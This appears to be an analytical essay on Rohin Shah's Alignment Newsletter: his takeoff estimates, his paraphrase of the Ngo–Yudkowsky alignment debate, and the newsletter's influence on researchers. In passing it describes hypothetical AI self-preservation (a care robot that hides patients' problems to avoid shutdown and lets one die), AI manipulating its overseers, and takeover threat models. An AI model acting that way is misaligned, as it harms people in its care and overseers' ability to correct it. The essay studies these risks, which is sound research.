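This is arithmetic on Shah's figures, and he might have given a different answer if asked directly. One of his replies to readers suggests a number towards the bottom of the table. A commenter imagined a continuous takeoff in which everyone relies on one approach to alignment that turns out to have a deep flaw. Failures accumulate over a couple of years, and nobody has time to develop an alternative. Shah agreed that this was plausible and said such cases were why his estimate was 90% rather than 95% or 99%. Taken literally, this means that 5 to 9 of his 10 percentage points of risk came from gradual takeoffs, which leaves a chance of only about 1% to 7% for a discontinuous one.

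Shah seems to have been more confident of gradual takeoff than Christiano, who later gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. They may have meant slightly different things by the term, but Shah said in the comments on issue 80 that he was thinking of Christiano's growth test. If Shah had combined Christiano's one in three with his own 70%, his estimate of total risk would have been at least 23%.

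He was confident even though he gave only a 30–40% chance that AGI would use essentially current techniques. Gleave, also a gradualist, thought it about as likely as not that AGI would be something radically different.

### What readers objected to

Some commenters thought Shah's title claimed too much. It suggested that AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists, but the interviews were mostly about AI systems that work against their operators. One commenter argued that "AI risk" had always covered more, including philosophical mistakes that people carry into AI and harms that fall only on future generations. Shah replied that he was optimistic about all the types of AI safety problem that people had proposed. He agreed that, other things being equal, harms that fell only on future people were more likely to happen, because people would care less about them.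 In the previous week, after talking to governance researchers, he had also become less optimistic about competition between developers.

The commenter had a point, at least about Christiano. In the newsletter, Shah wrote that Christiano thought "AI risk" reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. Christiano had told AI Impacts that the figure covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI isn't even trying to do so. It did not include all AI risk, or even most of what people normally worry about. A newsletter reader could easily have mistaken 10% for his estimate of the total.

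Another reader doubted that machine-learning researchers would solve problems as they came up. He thought they tended to try random fixes until something seemed to work. He pointed to image generators that produced beautiful pictures but silently failed to produce whole categories of image, a fault that researchers were slow to notice and then mostly patched. Shah answered that researchers do this when the results don't matter much, and asked for a case where a patch had done real damage. The reader cited the official report on an Uber self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian. The software couldn't reliably distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones, and he thought its developers had worked around this weakness instead of fixing it. Shah guessed that the engineers or managers had known about the risk and accepted it, but conceded that the case was evidence against his position.

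The same reader worried that the first accident frightening enough to change the field's habits would also be large enough to end everything. Shah thought a much smaller accident might be enough, such as a care robot that hides its patients' problems to avoid being shut down and lets one die. When the reader replied that a badly specified healthcare algorithm had already harmed many people, Shah revised his prediction. He now thought researchers would take the danger seriously if they believed AGI was near and had seen an AI deliberately cause harm that it knew nobody wanted. This claim is more specific than his original one and requires a rarer kind of warning.

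Christiano's prior argument also drew criticism because it seemed to confuse where value lies with what is likely. Suppose half of all possible worlds are robust and keep their full value, while the other half are fragile and each contain a hundred things that cut value by 10%. The robust worlds then hold more than 99.99% of the expected value, so it makes sense to act as if you live in one, but the chance that you do is still 50%. One commenter compared this to falling from a 90-storey building. Nearly all your hopes depend on there being a net below, but that doesn't make a net likely. After the email had gone out, Shah added a link to a comment on the subject beside the argument in the online version.

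The longest exchange about takeoff began with an imaginary laboratory that spends $1 billion on an automated search for neural-network designs and happens to find one that produces AGI. Shah asked why a $100 million search would not already have found something nearly as good. The larger search could test at most ten times as many designs, or designs ten times as large. If each design has a random score between 0 and 1, the best of 100 averages 0.990 and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999, so testing ten times as many designs hardly helps. He argued that a jump requires fragile designs, which stop working after the slightest change, and that trial and error can find those only by luck.

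The commenter replied that a search sometimes gets lucky, and that designs capable of AGI could be as rare as one in ten billion without being fragile. Shah thought that designs just short of AGI would then be a little less rare, so the cheaper search would have found them first. Shah's reply is good if laboratories increase their spending in modest steps and near misses are nearly as useful as successes. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the second condition, so the reply is unlikely to persuade anyone on Yudkowsky's side.

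Another commenter, who expected an early AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, disagreed with Shah about safety mainly because they had different views of takeoff. If no system improved itself explosively, he thought, people could probably correct their mistakes and would probably be fine. If one did, he expected neither coordination nor AI without goals to help much. Shah mostly agreed, and said that most of his own arguments don't work in that case.

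### What the label could and couldn't do

Shah told readers in the opening paragraph that the four researchers were optimists and that he was one of them. AI Impacts had sought out optimists, so the set was one-sided without Shah leaving out any pessimists. Readers who wanted to learn why optimists are optimistic got what the issue promised.

It is harder to judge from such a set how common gradualism was. Suppose 50 of a field's 100 researchers expect gradual takeoff, and 40 of those 50 are optimistic about safety, compared with 5 of the other 50. Four optimists picked at random would all be gradualists about 61% of the time, even though the field is evenly split. These numbers are invented, but the link between optimism and gradualism is real, and Bergal noticed it in the interviews.

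At least one commenter welcomed "a drift away from alarmism" among AI safety researchers, but the views of four people chosen for their optimism can't show such a drift. A reader of Bergal's own write-up worried instead that people would hear "optimist" and think the danger was negligible, when Shah and Christiano both put it near 10%. According to Bergal, many of the optimists also said they didn't understand MIRI's views well, so nobody in the newsletter issue could make the strongest case for an abrupt takeoff.

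The issue gave gradual takeoff much more room than the alternative, but in the form that is easiest for readers to correct for. Omitting the qualifications around the 90% and 10% figures was arguably more misleading than the choice of guests, because no label warned readers about the omission. Shah still thought the subject deserved this much space in 2021, when *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* listed safety by default among the topics detailed and important enough for a whole issue, along with Cartesian frames and biological anchors.

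### Continuity at Google DeepMind

Shah later joined DeepMind, where a version of this view became a working assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. Shah is the first of 30 authors, so the paper isn't simply his opinion. One of its five core assumptions is "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI ability will increase fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. The paper makes no assumption about how quickly ability will increase in calendar time.

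This assumption of continuity is weaker than the claim Shah had defended under issue 80. Suppose AI gains one level of ability each time research effort doubles, which at first takes two years. AI then takes over the research, and effort starts to double every month. New levels arrive 24 times as fast, and the world economy could go straight from ordinary growth to doubling within a year, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The assumption still holds, because each doubling of effort still adds one level. Shah and colleagues consider such a feedback loop plausible and think there is a significant chance it would look like a large jump when progress is measured over time. Shah had hinted at the distinction in 2020, when he told a commenter that deep-learning trends probably extrapolated well with computing power but badly with time.

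Continuous progress lets the authors test their methods on each generation of systems and prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. They leave some dangers for later, including new ones that superintelligence might bring, because they expect to have warning. Their approach can tolerate surprises that are rare, fairly small and confined to one skill. An AI that suddenly became excellent at a single task would probably still be limited by its other weaknesses.

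They had much more evidence for this than Shah had in 2020. They cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. They also cite a less precise study by Owen, which predicted scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 points, which could hide a fairly important surprise. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90%, and their two examples both involved roughly ten times as much computing power. A smoother measure can often make such a jump disappear, but they admit that people may think of that measure only afterwards, and that what matters in practice is usually whether the AI can do the task.

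On future discontinuities, they cite Christiano's 2018 work and AI Impacts' research, and agree that the arguments are weak. They still take Yudkowsky's points about feedback loops seriously and accept that such loops could drastically speed up progress, but they don't expect a jump relative to the inputs.

The authors think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. As progress becomes less predictable, developers need wider safety margins, until adequate protection becomes too burdensome to be practical. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, as Byrnes expects, many of the paper's plans would no longer be appropriate and the authors would have to rethink their approach fundamentally. Unlike Shah in 2019, they don't give a numerical estimate of the danger in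 that case.

Continuity also doesn't guarantee enough time for safety research. In the example above, safety researchers would have to work 24 times as fast to keep up, and the authors expect that AI would need to do much of the work. The authors find it hard to predict whether automation will eventually help safety research as much as it helps research on making AI more capable.

Critics have since asked Shah whether any of this could work for superintelligence. He replied that his plan, to the extent he has one, is to keep forecasting abilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He accepted that safety methods must at some point carry over from AI systems that can't take over the world to systems that can. But he thought this gap was much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, a Google model of the time, and superintelligence. The gap will be that small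 only if developers build systems of intermediate ability first and have time to learn from them.

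## Paraphrase: how the newsletter restated Yudkowsky's argument

Readers of the Alignment Newsletter could discount Shah's signed opinions, but not mistakes in his summaries. Most of his drafts are private, so it is hard to know how often the summaries were wrong. One draft that became public summarised a long debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky about how difficult alignment is, which began in September 2021 in text chats that MIRI set up. Shah emailed them the draft on 6 November and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. He found a conversation much harder to summarise accurately than a post or a paper.

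*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) includes the draft, the emails about it, and a discussion that MIRI dates to 6–14 November. Shah's revised summary led issue 171 in January 2022, and its text accompanies the audio version, *Alignment Newsletter #171* (Alignment Newsletter Podcast, 2022).

### The argument Shah was summarising

In the printed version, Yudkowsky's argument has four steps:

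1. Developers will very likely keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either the world is destroyed, or somebody uses AI for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop any careless developer from destroying the world later.
2. Both outcomes require plans that can reshape the world. The simplest way to get such plans is "consequentialist" reasoning, which means forecasting what might happen, weighing the results and looking for ways around obstacles. Long lists of shallow rules of thumb, which is how Shah described current deep learning, probably won't be enough.
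3. Developers select AI systems for impressive results, so they will eventually get systems that reason in this way. But the selection doesn't determine what goals the plans serve, and most goals give a system reasons to survive and seek power, which would lead to human extinction. We should therefore expect a catastrophe by default.
4. None of the methods people have suggested seems to prevent this.

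Ngo replied that people might save the world with AI that could not destroy it, for instance by having the AI do alignment research. He also suggested AI that states plans without carrying them out, AI with constrained reasoning, and AI that mainly aims to produce plans with certain properties, such as deference to the user. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people would agree not to use the riskiest systems.

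### What the two debaters corrected

The table compares the draft with the printed version.

| Passage | Draft | Issue 171 | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to Yudkowsky's case | His "main argument" | His argument "in this dialogue" | Emphasis |
| Conclusion of step 3 | Catastrophe, unless people find a way to constrain the goals that plans serve | Catastrophe "by default" | Mostly vocabulary |
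| Ngo's first reply | "Narrow AI" could save the world but can't destroy it | AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency could help save it | Vocabulary and substance |
| Yudkowsky on AI that does alignment research | "Plausible", but such AI probably won't become good enough | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already | Substance |
| Yudkowsky on AI that only states plans | An improvement, but not a big one | The plan itself is risky, with no mention of an improvement | Substance |

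Yudkowsky asked people not to call anything his main argument unless he had called it that himself. He had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions, and other questions would have brought out other points. On the same day, he added a preface to the debate with the same request, because he thought summaries might be a major way for such a long discussion to spread. He suggested writing "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", which involves guessing what he considers most important.

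Shah agreed to the change but still wanted to tell readers whether refuting the argument would make Yudkowsky much more hopeful, or would hardly matter because he had several independent reasons to expect doom. Yudkowsky did not answer this question in the published emails. The printed wording is accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether a good reply to these four steps would also address Yudkowsky's overall case for expecting doom.

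On step 3, Yudkowsky objected that he didn't think about the problem as constraining the goals of plans, and that he didn't rule out huge sections of the possible solutions. He suggested the phrase "by default", which Shah used. Shah asked whether he should also change an earlier sentence in the step, about selection not constraining the goals, noting that the argument seemed to need something like it. He got no published answer to this either, and the sentence went into print, so step 3 is still partly in Shah's terms.

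Ngo made a similar complaint about "narrow AI". He meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including an "oracle", an AGI that only answers questions, which he wouldn't call narrow. Shah's wording was understandable, because *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI had met several grand challenges, such as chess, with far less generality than people expected. But Shah's draft also wrongly attributed to Ngo the argument that people would carry out an AI's plans for saving the world but not its plans for destroying it. Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world. Shah deleted the argument and used Ngo's description of the systems.

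The draft's most serious mistake was to say that Yudkowsky doubted AI built from shallow rules of thumb would ever do alignment research better than people. He actually objected that an AI able to do such work would be dangerous because of how powerful the work is, whatever method produced it. He compared a safely weak system that does world-saving work to "nonwet water". In the debate with Ngo, he had said that a system that has learned to drive red cars very well can very nearly drive blue ones, even if it has never driven one. He thought the skills needed to solve alignment and to take over the world overlapped in much the same way.

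Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky had used the word "plausible" himself, ranking this approach among the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance. Shah accepted, though, that a more plausible miracle is still a miracle. He then proposed a new sentence and printed it with only a small change.

Yudkowsky denied that having an AI only state plans was a significant improvement if people were going to use those plans to save the world. If the plans were too weak for that, he said, the AI would be safe but useless. His colleague Nate Soares might well have accepted the draft wording that Yudkowsky rejected, since Soares said the next day that not letting the AI execute its plans does "very little (not nothing, but very little)".

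### A misunderstanding the emails missed

Shah discovered only through the chat that he had misread another part of the same point. When Yudkowsky said that the plan itself was dangerous, Shah took him to mean that any plan for building powerful nanotechnology was dangerous, whoever wrote it. That seemed obviously false to Shah if the planner had good motives, so he asked whether a much more intelligent human would be unable to write a plan for helping an alien civilisation while accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares answered that he would be capable of helping the aliens but wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky gave much the same answer.

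Shah then reinterpreted the claim to mean that reading a superintelligence's plan makes people no safer, because the superintelligence would choose a plan that convinced them and killed them anyway.

The printed summary gives only a weaker version of this argument, in which a plan for the wrong goal can cause extinction if people don't understand it. But someone fooled by a plan may be sure they understand it. The difference affects Shah's opinion below the summary, where he argues that plans would have to be quite complicated before the people carrying them out failed to notice where they led. A reader who knew that the AI might select plans for being convincing could reasonably expect people to miss this with simpler plans. Shah had the stronger version in November, but the issue printed the weaker one in January, despite a check by both debaters and a long conversation afterwards.

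### Did the errors lean one way?

Yudkowsky objected to four of the eight passages that described his views, counting the introduction, the four steps and the three replies separately. Ngo objected to two of his five, counting his rewording of the point about properties of plans. Shah therefore seems to have had about as much trouble paraphrasing Ngo, the more optimistic debater, as Yudkowsky, the pessimist, although the numbers are too small for a real comparison.

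Two of the errors, the word "plausible" and the small improvement he supposedly granted, clearly made Yudkowsky sound milder. If such errors were equally likely to go either way, both would make him sound milder a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the newsletter tended to soften his views. Calling the argument his main one did not change how likely he seemed to think disaster was, but it made his case look easier to refute.

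The phrase about constraining goals could have made Yudkowsky's view sound either more hopeful or bleaker than it was. In ordinary speech, "disaster unless we do X" suggests that X is a definite job somebody might finish, which makes the problem sound solvable. Taken strictly, it means that only X can help, which is the bleaker reading Yudkowsky complained about. He did not object to sounding conditional, since his own replacement, "by default", also leaves room for people to prevent the catastrophe.

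The draft also needed correcting on Ngo's position. It overstated his optimism about how people would use narrow AI, and it made his proposal seem less ambitious than it was by leaving out general systems.

Elsewhere, people made Yudkowsky sound more pessimistic than he was. Ngo recalled that during the debate he kept saying "oh so you think X is impossible", and Yudkowsky kept answering that it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that the hard part was doing it correctly on the first try, when failure kills you. In *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), a writer who basically agreed with Yudkowsky reported that some readers were turning his claim that the situation was dire into a claim that it was hopeless. Yudkowsky, in turn, wasn't sure he could summarise Ngo's position "in a non-straw way", or without caricaturing it,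 when Ngo asked him to.

Most of the problems in Shah's draft look like the ordinary loss from restating one person's ideas in another's vocabulary. In the two softer passages, Shah may have filled gaps in his understanding of the argument with what seemed reasonable to him, since he found it plausible that fairly safe AI could do useful alignment research. Filling gaps this way could also have unintentionally tilted other summaries slightly towards his own views.

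### Where gradualism came in

In his draft opinion, Shah strongly agreed that consequentialist reasoning was frightening and that people would build systems capable of it, but he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky for three reasons. Methods like Ngo's might keep AI safe up to a higher level of intelligence, perhaps high enough for a pivotal act. AI might have good enough goals without much work on alignment. And he expected people to coordinate somewhat to avoid the riskiest actions.

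Shah then wrote that he wished the debaters had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do better alignment research, and he explained his disagreement with Yudkowsky on this in terms of takeoff. Shah expected an AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually until they amounted to consequentialist planning. He thought Yudkowsky expected "a sharper qualitative change" from one to the other. If Shah is right, there should be a period when AI is good enough to help with alignment research but not good enough at planning to be dangerous. If the change is sharp, that period could be very short or might not happen.

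This sentence appeared word for word in issue 171. Earlier in the same paragraph, Shah replaced "narrow AI" with "non-scary AI". The new term is vague but describes the dispute better, because Yudkowsky's point was about how dangerous such an AI would be, not how many subjects it could handle.

Shah marked his description of Yudkowsky as a guess with "I think", and it seems fair. Yudkowsky quoted the passage in the chat without disputing what it attributed to him. In the debate with Ngo, he had doubted that making networks like GPT-3 larger would be enough to reach AGI, and had expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that could destroy the world if somebody turned it up. He allowed for slower change in some areas. For example, he thought an AI trained on proving theorems might take longer to become dangerous than one trained on more profitable work.

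The four printed steps include none of these expectations about timing. Yudkowsky had also told Ngo that, at best, only a few developers would have dangerous AGI for three months to two years, and that somebody would have to carry out the pivotal act in that time. The summary restates this as a need to act before a careless developer destroys the world. Shah's opinion is therefore the only part of the entry that discusses takeoff.

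This was probably a matter of space, because Shah knew that takeoff was part of the pessimists' case. On 7 November, Soares suggested that Shah try to state MIRI's view well enough for its holders to accept it. Shah wrote that the central difficulty was getting an AI to care about the right goal. Developers can't train it directly on what people would ideally want, and even if they could, it might learn a different goal that matched the right one during training. He listed several things that would make this harder, including neural networks that nobody can read, competition between developers, and a fast or discontinuous takeoff that left little time to understand the situation. Soares called this "Passable" but noted that Shah had left out, among other things, that a mistake on the first real attempt would tend to kill you.

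The next entry in issue 171 was about takeoff itself. Shah summarised the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano as five ideas behind the discontinuous view and four behind the continuous one, so the gradual side didn't get more space. He thought the two had mostly talked past each other, and he left out their attempts to answer one another. He wrote that the ideas seemed compatible and that he believed all of them to some degree. Leaving out the objections is likely to have made the ideas look more compatible, though Shah did say that the two must disagree about something not yet explicit.

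Shah and the pessimists still disagreed about this a year later. *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023) reports that in a December 2022 discussion, Connor Leahy, who was much more pessimistic than Shah, considered sudden increases in ability a core difficulty of alignment.

### Abstract hopes and abstract fears

Yudkowsky also had a broader complaint, which would apply to even the most careful summary. He thought people were optimistic about AGI because they described it too abstractly to notice when their hopes were incompatible. For example, an optimist might hope for an AI that "just helps humans". Asked how powerful it is, the optimist may picture it supplying complete recipes for nanotechnology and answer that it is powerful enough to save the world. Asked how safe it is, the same person may picture it giving a mathematician a hint and answer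 that it is very safe. The optimist never has to describe a single system that fits both answers. Yudkowsky thought the conflict became obvious once somebody described a real plan, because nobody could check megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms.

He then quoted the end of Shah's draft opinion and asked what it would look like, concretely, for a safely narrow AI to help with alignment research. Shah offered three main examples:

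- An AI inspects another network and gives its parts names that people can understand, such as a phrase, a picture or a paragraph.
- An AI works out how a network operates and rewrites it as readable computer code.
- An AI searches for inputs that would make another system behave badly, and developers use them for testing or further training.

Yudkowsky thought all of these were reasonable to try, and had many similar ideas himself. He guessed that about 5% of such ideas work, so testing 60 of his own might produce three successes. But he expected better inspection tools to give developers stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, without showing them how to build systems that weren't. Shah pointed out that his third example was a way of changing the system, though he expected Yudkowsky to dismiss it as a trick.

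Yudkowsky's demand for detail clarified what Shah meant by "AI helps with alignment". Yudkowsky had thought it might mean brilliant systems that hand over a complete solution, assistants that do literature reviews, or tools for inspecting and training neural networks. Shah said he meant the tools, and agreed that it was good to separate the three. But he still thought their disagreement didn't come from vagueness, since he remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky even after being specific.

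Shah also said that he could easily picture a hostile superintelligence designing a deadly germ, but that stories of doom seemed to him just as vague about how people had built the superintelligence and why it was so badly misaligned. Yudkowsky answered with a scenario. Researchers scale up a system similar to DeepMind's MuZero and train it on video games, text, images, puzzles and robot tasks. It learns to plan from the games and learns from the text about the people who write it. It also learns that people affect some of its tasks, and starts to manipulate those people. The company recognises this as a warning but has no real fix, while AGI keeps getting easier for everybody else to build.

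Shah accepted most of this but expected it to happen more slowly. His doubts were about whether a system that learned good behaviour on safe tasks would keep it on dangerous ones. He imagined an AI that learns from users' ratings how to answer emails and messages. Yudkowsky was confident that its planning ability would carry over to world-changing tasks but its willingness to accept correction would not. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure, and asked for a concrete account of how the failure would happen. He got several arguments for expecting failure, but no worked example as detailed as the MuZero story.

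Ngo had made a related complaint in the public discussion of the debate. Yudkowsky had argued that his idea of consequentialism was more like probability theory or calculus than like a theory of gravity, so the question was whether real AI systems would resemble the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had defined it well enough to predict anything, and compared it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity. Successful advance predictions would have reassured him. Yudkowsky's distinction is fair, but it doesn't tell an outsider how to check the resemblance before AGI exists. In a later exchange, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA discussion*, one participant thought that nobody can fill in such stories completely, and that people instead develop intuitions about which stories are coherent and only occasionally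 test them by working out the details.

If Yudkowsky was right about abstraction, short summaries favour optimists no matter who writes them, because summarisers cut examples first. The first entry in issue 171 partly fits this. It omits Yudkowsky's examples of nanotechnology and red and blue cars, but it also omits the other side's examples, the theorem-proving AI that Ngo had discussed and the three tools that Shah had described in November.

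The corrected sentence about alignment research shows how a paraphrase can mislead. In the newsletter, Shah wrote that AI which helps enough to make a difference is almost certainly dangerous already. Shah thought tools that somewhat reduced the risk would make a difference. Yudkowsky had described three such tools and called them inadequate, not dangerous. As Shah understood him, Yudkowsky would count AI help as sufficient only if it produced a plan with a real chance of success that didn't depend on a miracle. A reader who took "make a difference" in Shah's sense would think Yudkowsky considered even the modest tools dangerous.

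### One checked summary among 173 issues

This was probably one of the newsletter's hardest summaries to write. The source was a long live conversation between people who often misunderstood each other, and one of them cared unusually strongly about how others described his views. Papers and posts are usually easier to summarize because they state their own conclusions. Their authors usually asked Shah for only small corrections, so an error in nearly half the passages was probably far from typical of his drafts.

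The printed version was also checked more than most summaries could have been. Both debaters replied within hours, and Shah then spent days discussing the pessimistic view with Yudkowsky and Soares. A summary of MIRI's ideas that nobody at MIRI had checked would probably have kept mistakes like the one about alignment research. This may have been especially true early on. According to Bergal's *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Shah said in his 2019 interview that he understood other people's viewpoints much less well than he would like.

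Readers probably didn't catch many of the errors. On LessWrong, nearly half of the 173 issues that Shah lists have no comments, and issue 171 has one. The emails that let anyone compare that issue's draft with the published text came out in March 2022, more than five weeks after the issue.

The newsletter was probably more reliable on the broad outline of a disagreement. In January 2020, Shah wrote in *AN #80* that MIRI seemed to consider its arguments very strong, while Christiano found them plausible but not extremely strong evidence. After two days of talking to Yudkowsky and Soares in 2021, he still thought their confidence was the main thing he didn't understand. He agreed that a guarantee of safety would require solving each problem they named, but he didn't see why leaving one unsolved meant almost certain death. Readers could learn from issue 171 which side expected a sharp change,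 but they would have needed to read the debate to learn the reasons behind Yudkowsky's confidence.

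## Influence: whether the channels changed what researchers believed

The claim that the forum and the newsletter made researchers more gradualist needs four premises:

- Safety researchers read the two channels.
- What they read there favoured gradual takeoff more than the research of the time did.
- Reading it changed their beliefs about takeoff.
- No other cause explains the change as well.

The evidence that either channel was tilted is weak. The forum's entry rules probably favoured theory slightly, while the newsletter leaned towards gradualism mainly in opinions that Shah signed and, less visibly, in a few summaries. The other premises depend on evidence about readers, which is much scarcer. Nobody appears to have published a survey that asked safety researchers about takeoff in early 2018 and asked the same people again a few years later.

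### Who read the newsletter

On 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Just over half of them opened a typical issue, and 10–15% clicked on a link. Two years later it had 2,443 subscribers, of whom about 39% opened an issue and 4% clicked. The number of people opening each issue therefore roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950, while the number clicking stayed near 100. The share of those opening an issue who clicked through to an original article fell from 20–30% to about 10%. Some of the others had probably read the originals already, but many must have known an article only through the newsletter.

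These counts leave out people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter, and they include hundreds of people who weren't safety researchers. Shah guessed that even if most of the field's technical and policy researchers had subscribed, they would account for only 100–200 of the 889 subscribers. He also looked up 25 subscribers picked at random.

| Kind of subscriber | Number out of 25 |
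|---|---|
| Researcher with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Could not easily be found | 5 |
| Member of the existential-risk community | 4 |
| Student | 3 |
| Interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researcher sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
| Involved with an AI start-up | 2 |

At four in 25, about 140 subscribers would be from the existential-risk community, which fits Shah's guess. But with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 310. Shah had met eight of the 25 and heard of two more, and he found it very hard to work out why the others subscribed.

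The newsletter could have reached the whole safety field and still been almost unknown in machine learning. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, 15,920 different authors submitted papers in 2019 to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Even if every subscriber had been among them, subscribers would have made up less than 6% of the total. Nearly all respondents to surveys of machine-learning researchers were therefore non-readers, which makes those surveys poor evidence about the newsletter's readers but useful for comparison.

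Shah believed in 2019 that nearly everyone in the safety field read the newsletter. A survey from June and July 2022 suggests a more limited reach, at least by then. The host of a podcast on AI safety research collected usable ratings from 99 people for two dozen books, courses, newsletters and other resources. People rated only those they had spent more than half an hour on. The host published an average and a total rating for each resource, and dividing the total by the average gives roughly the number of people who had used it.

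Among people trying to move into technical alignment work, at least 28 had used the newsletter. Among those who already spent some time on technical alignment problems, about 16 had used it, about 14 had used MIRI's *Embedded Agency* and at least 18 had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Among those whose paid job was technical alignment research, at most 6 had used the newsletter and at least 8 had used *Embedded Agency*. (The paid researchers who did read the newsletter rated it very highly, at 3.2 out of 4.)

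These groups overlap, the respondents chose to take part, and the newsletter had nearly ended by the time of the survey, so the figures can't disprove what Shah believed about 2019. But they suggest that any influence was probably greatest among newcomers. They also show that working researchers did not read only Shah, since they were about as likely to have spent time on MIRI's own introduction to its research.

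There is less evidence about who read the forum. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the 22 respondents said they mainly shared their alignment research on the forum. The sample is small, and where respondents published doesn't show what they read or believed.

### How a belief could spread without new evidence

Shah thought the most serious harm the newsletter might cause was an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it and then count one another's agreement as evidence.

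Suppose ten researchers begin with even odds between gradual and abrupt takeoff. An editor studies one argument and concludes that it makes gradual takeoff twice as likely as abrupt takeoff. The researchers trust him and adopt his odds of 2 to 1, which is reasonable if he is right about the argument. One of them asks the other nine for their views and finds that they all favour gradual takeoff. She assumes that each of them reached this view separately, from evidence as strong as the editor's, so she doubles her own odds nine times and gets 1,024 to 1, although all ten are relying on the same argument.

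If she then finds an equally strong argument for an abrupt takeoff, it should return her to even odds, but it only lowers her odds in favor of a gradual takeoff from 1,024 to 1 down to 512 to 1. She may not bother to mention the argument, and then her colleagues would never hear the one piece of evidence that should change their minds.

Shah doubted that most individual ideas could spread this way, because each issue contained so much that some readers would forget any given item. He worried only about big ideas that he repeated often, chiefly his opposition to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking. He was not too worried even about that, because their view still seemed quite prevalent among researchers. He also said he would be very surprised if existing researchers had adopted such a big idea solely because others believed it, though he acknowledged that they might give other people's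 views too much weight.

That is some reassurance about the first year, but not about later ones. Shah was judging how common the view was, not how fast that was changing, and a common view can still be losing supporters quickly. His point about existing researchers also doesn't cover newcomers, who had the least evidence of their own and the most reason to trust an experienced guide.

The lack of comments on the newsletter doesn't settle the matter either. Shah considered whether people only used it as a reading list, or whether what he said was reasonable. His best guess was that he told readers things they hadn't known but agreed with as soon as they read them, but readers in a cascade would also agree without commenting.

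*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* provides better evidence against a strong cascade. It describes an August 2020 survey that asked 135 safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Seventy-five replied. On average they rated all the scenarios about equally likely, but individuals had strong and conflicting opinions. If the field had absorbed a single picture of AI risk from a newsletter that nearly everyone read, their answers should have been much more alike. A narrower cascade about takeoff remains possible, since two people can both expect gradual progress and disagree about how it leads to disaster.

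### When opinion began to move

A cause has to come before its effect, so the date of the shift matters, and people who were there remember it differently.

In a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one researcher said he was pretty confident that average views had changed over the previous three years among effective altruists focused on the long-run future, a group that overlaps heavily with AI safety. He remembered a strong feeling that AGI would probably arrive suddenly, and thought people had since become less confident of that. He warned that his memory might be exaggerated.

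Another participant said this mostly did not match his experience. In the summer of 2017 he had already heard a lot of talk, including from staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model of AI risk. At an event on AI strategy in late 2017 or early 2018, he did not find rapid takeoff a particularly common view. Most people he could think of who had a considered opinion in 2017 still held roughly the same one.

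If he was right, part of the shift happened before either channel existed. But in February 2018 Christiano wrote that lots of people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him about takeoff, and that he didn't feel he really understood the fast-takeoff view. Both accounts could be true if gradualism was already common inside a few organisations and took longer to reach everyone else. In that case the newsletter and the forum would have done more to spread the view to others than to persuade the people who first held it.

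The researcher who remembered a large shift also raised the possibility that people had misjudged one another's views. He thought they had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. A newsletter issue about four optimists could correct that mistake without offering any new arguments. Its readers would learn what Christiano believed, and those inclined to defer to him would change their own views. The researcher thought there had been too much of this deference. The other participant had also seen some, mostly in 2016 and 2017, and recalled people interpreting brief, cryptic remarks at length when it wasn't even clear who had made them. A signed opinion in a newsletter was easier to trace and question.

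### Other things that could have changed minds

Several other causes were at work in the same years. The table gives the pattern each would produce if it were the main one.

| Cause | When views should change | Whose views should change |
|---|---|---|
| The newsletter or the forum | After a person starts reading, or after issues and posts about takeoff | Readers, more than similar people who don't read them |
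| Christiano's essay | From February 2018 | People who read the essay or heard its arguments, however they found them |
| MIRI's decision to publish less | From late 2018, with some reversal once Yudkowsky published long debates in late 2021 | Anyone who relied on public arguments, including non-readers |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | After early 2019 and mid-2020 | People who follow language models, inside and outside safety research |
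| Hiring | As newcomers join the field | Possibly nobody's, since the average can change without anyone changing their mind |

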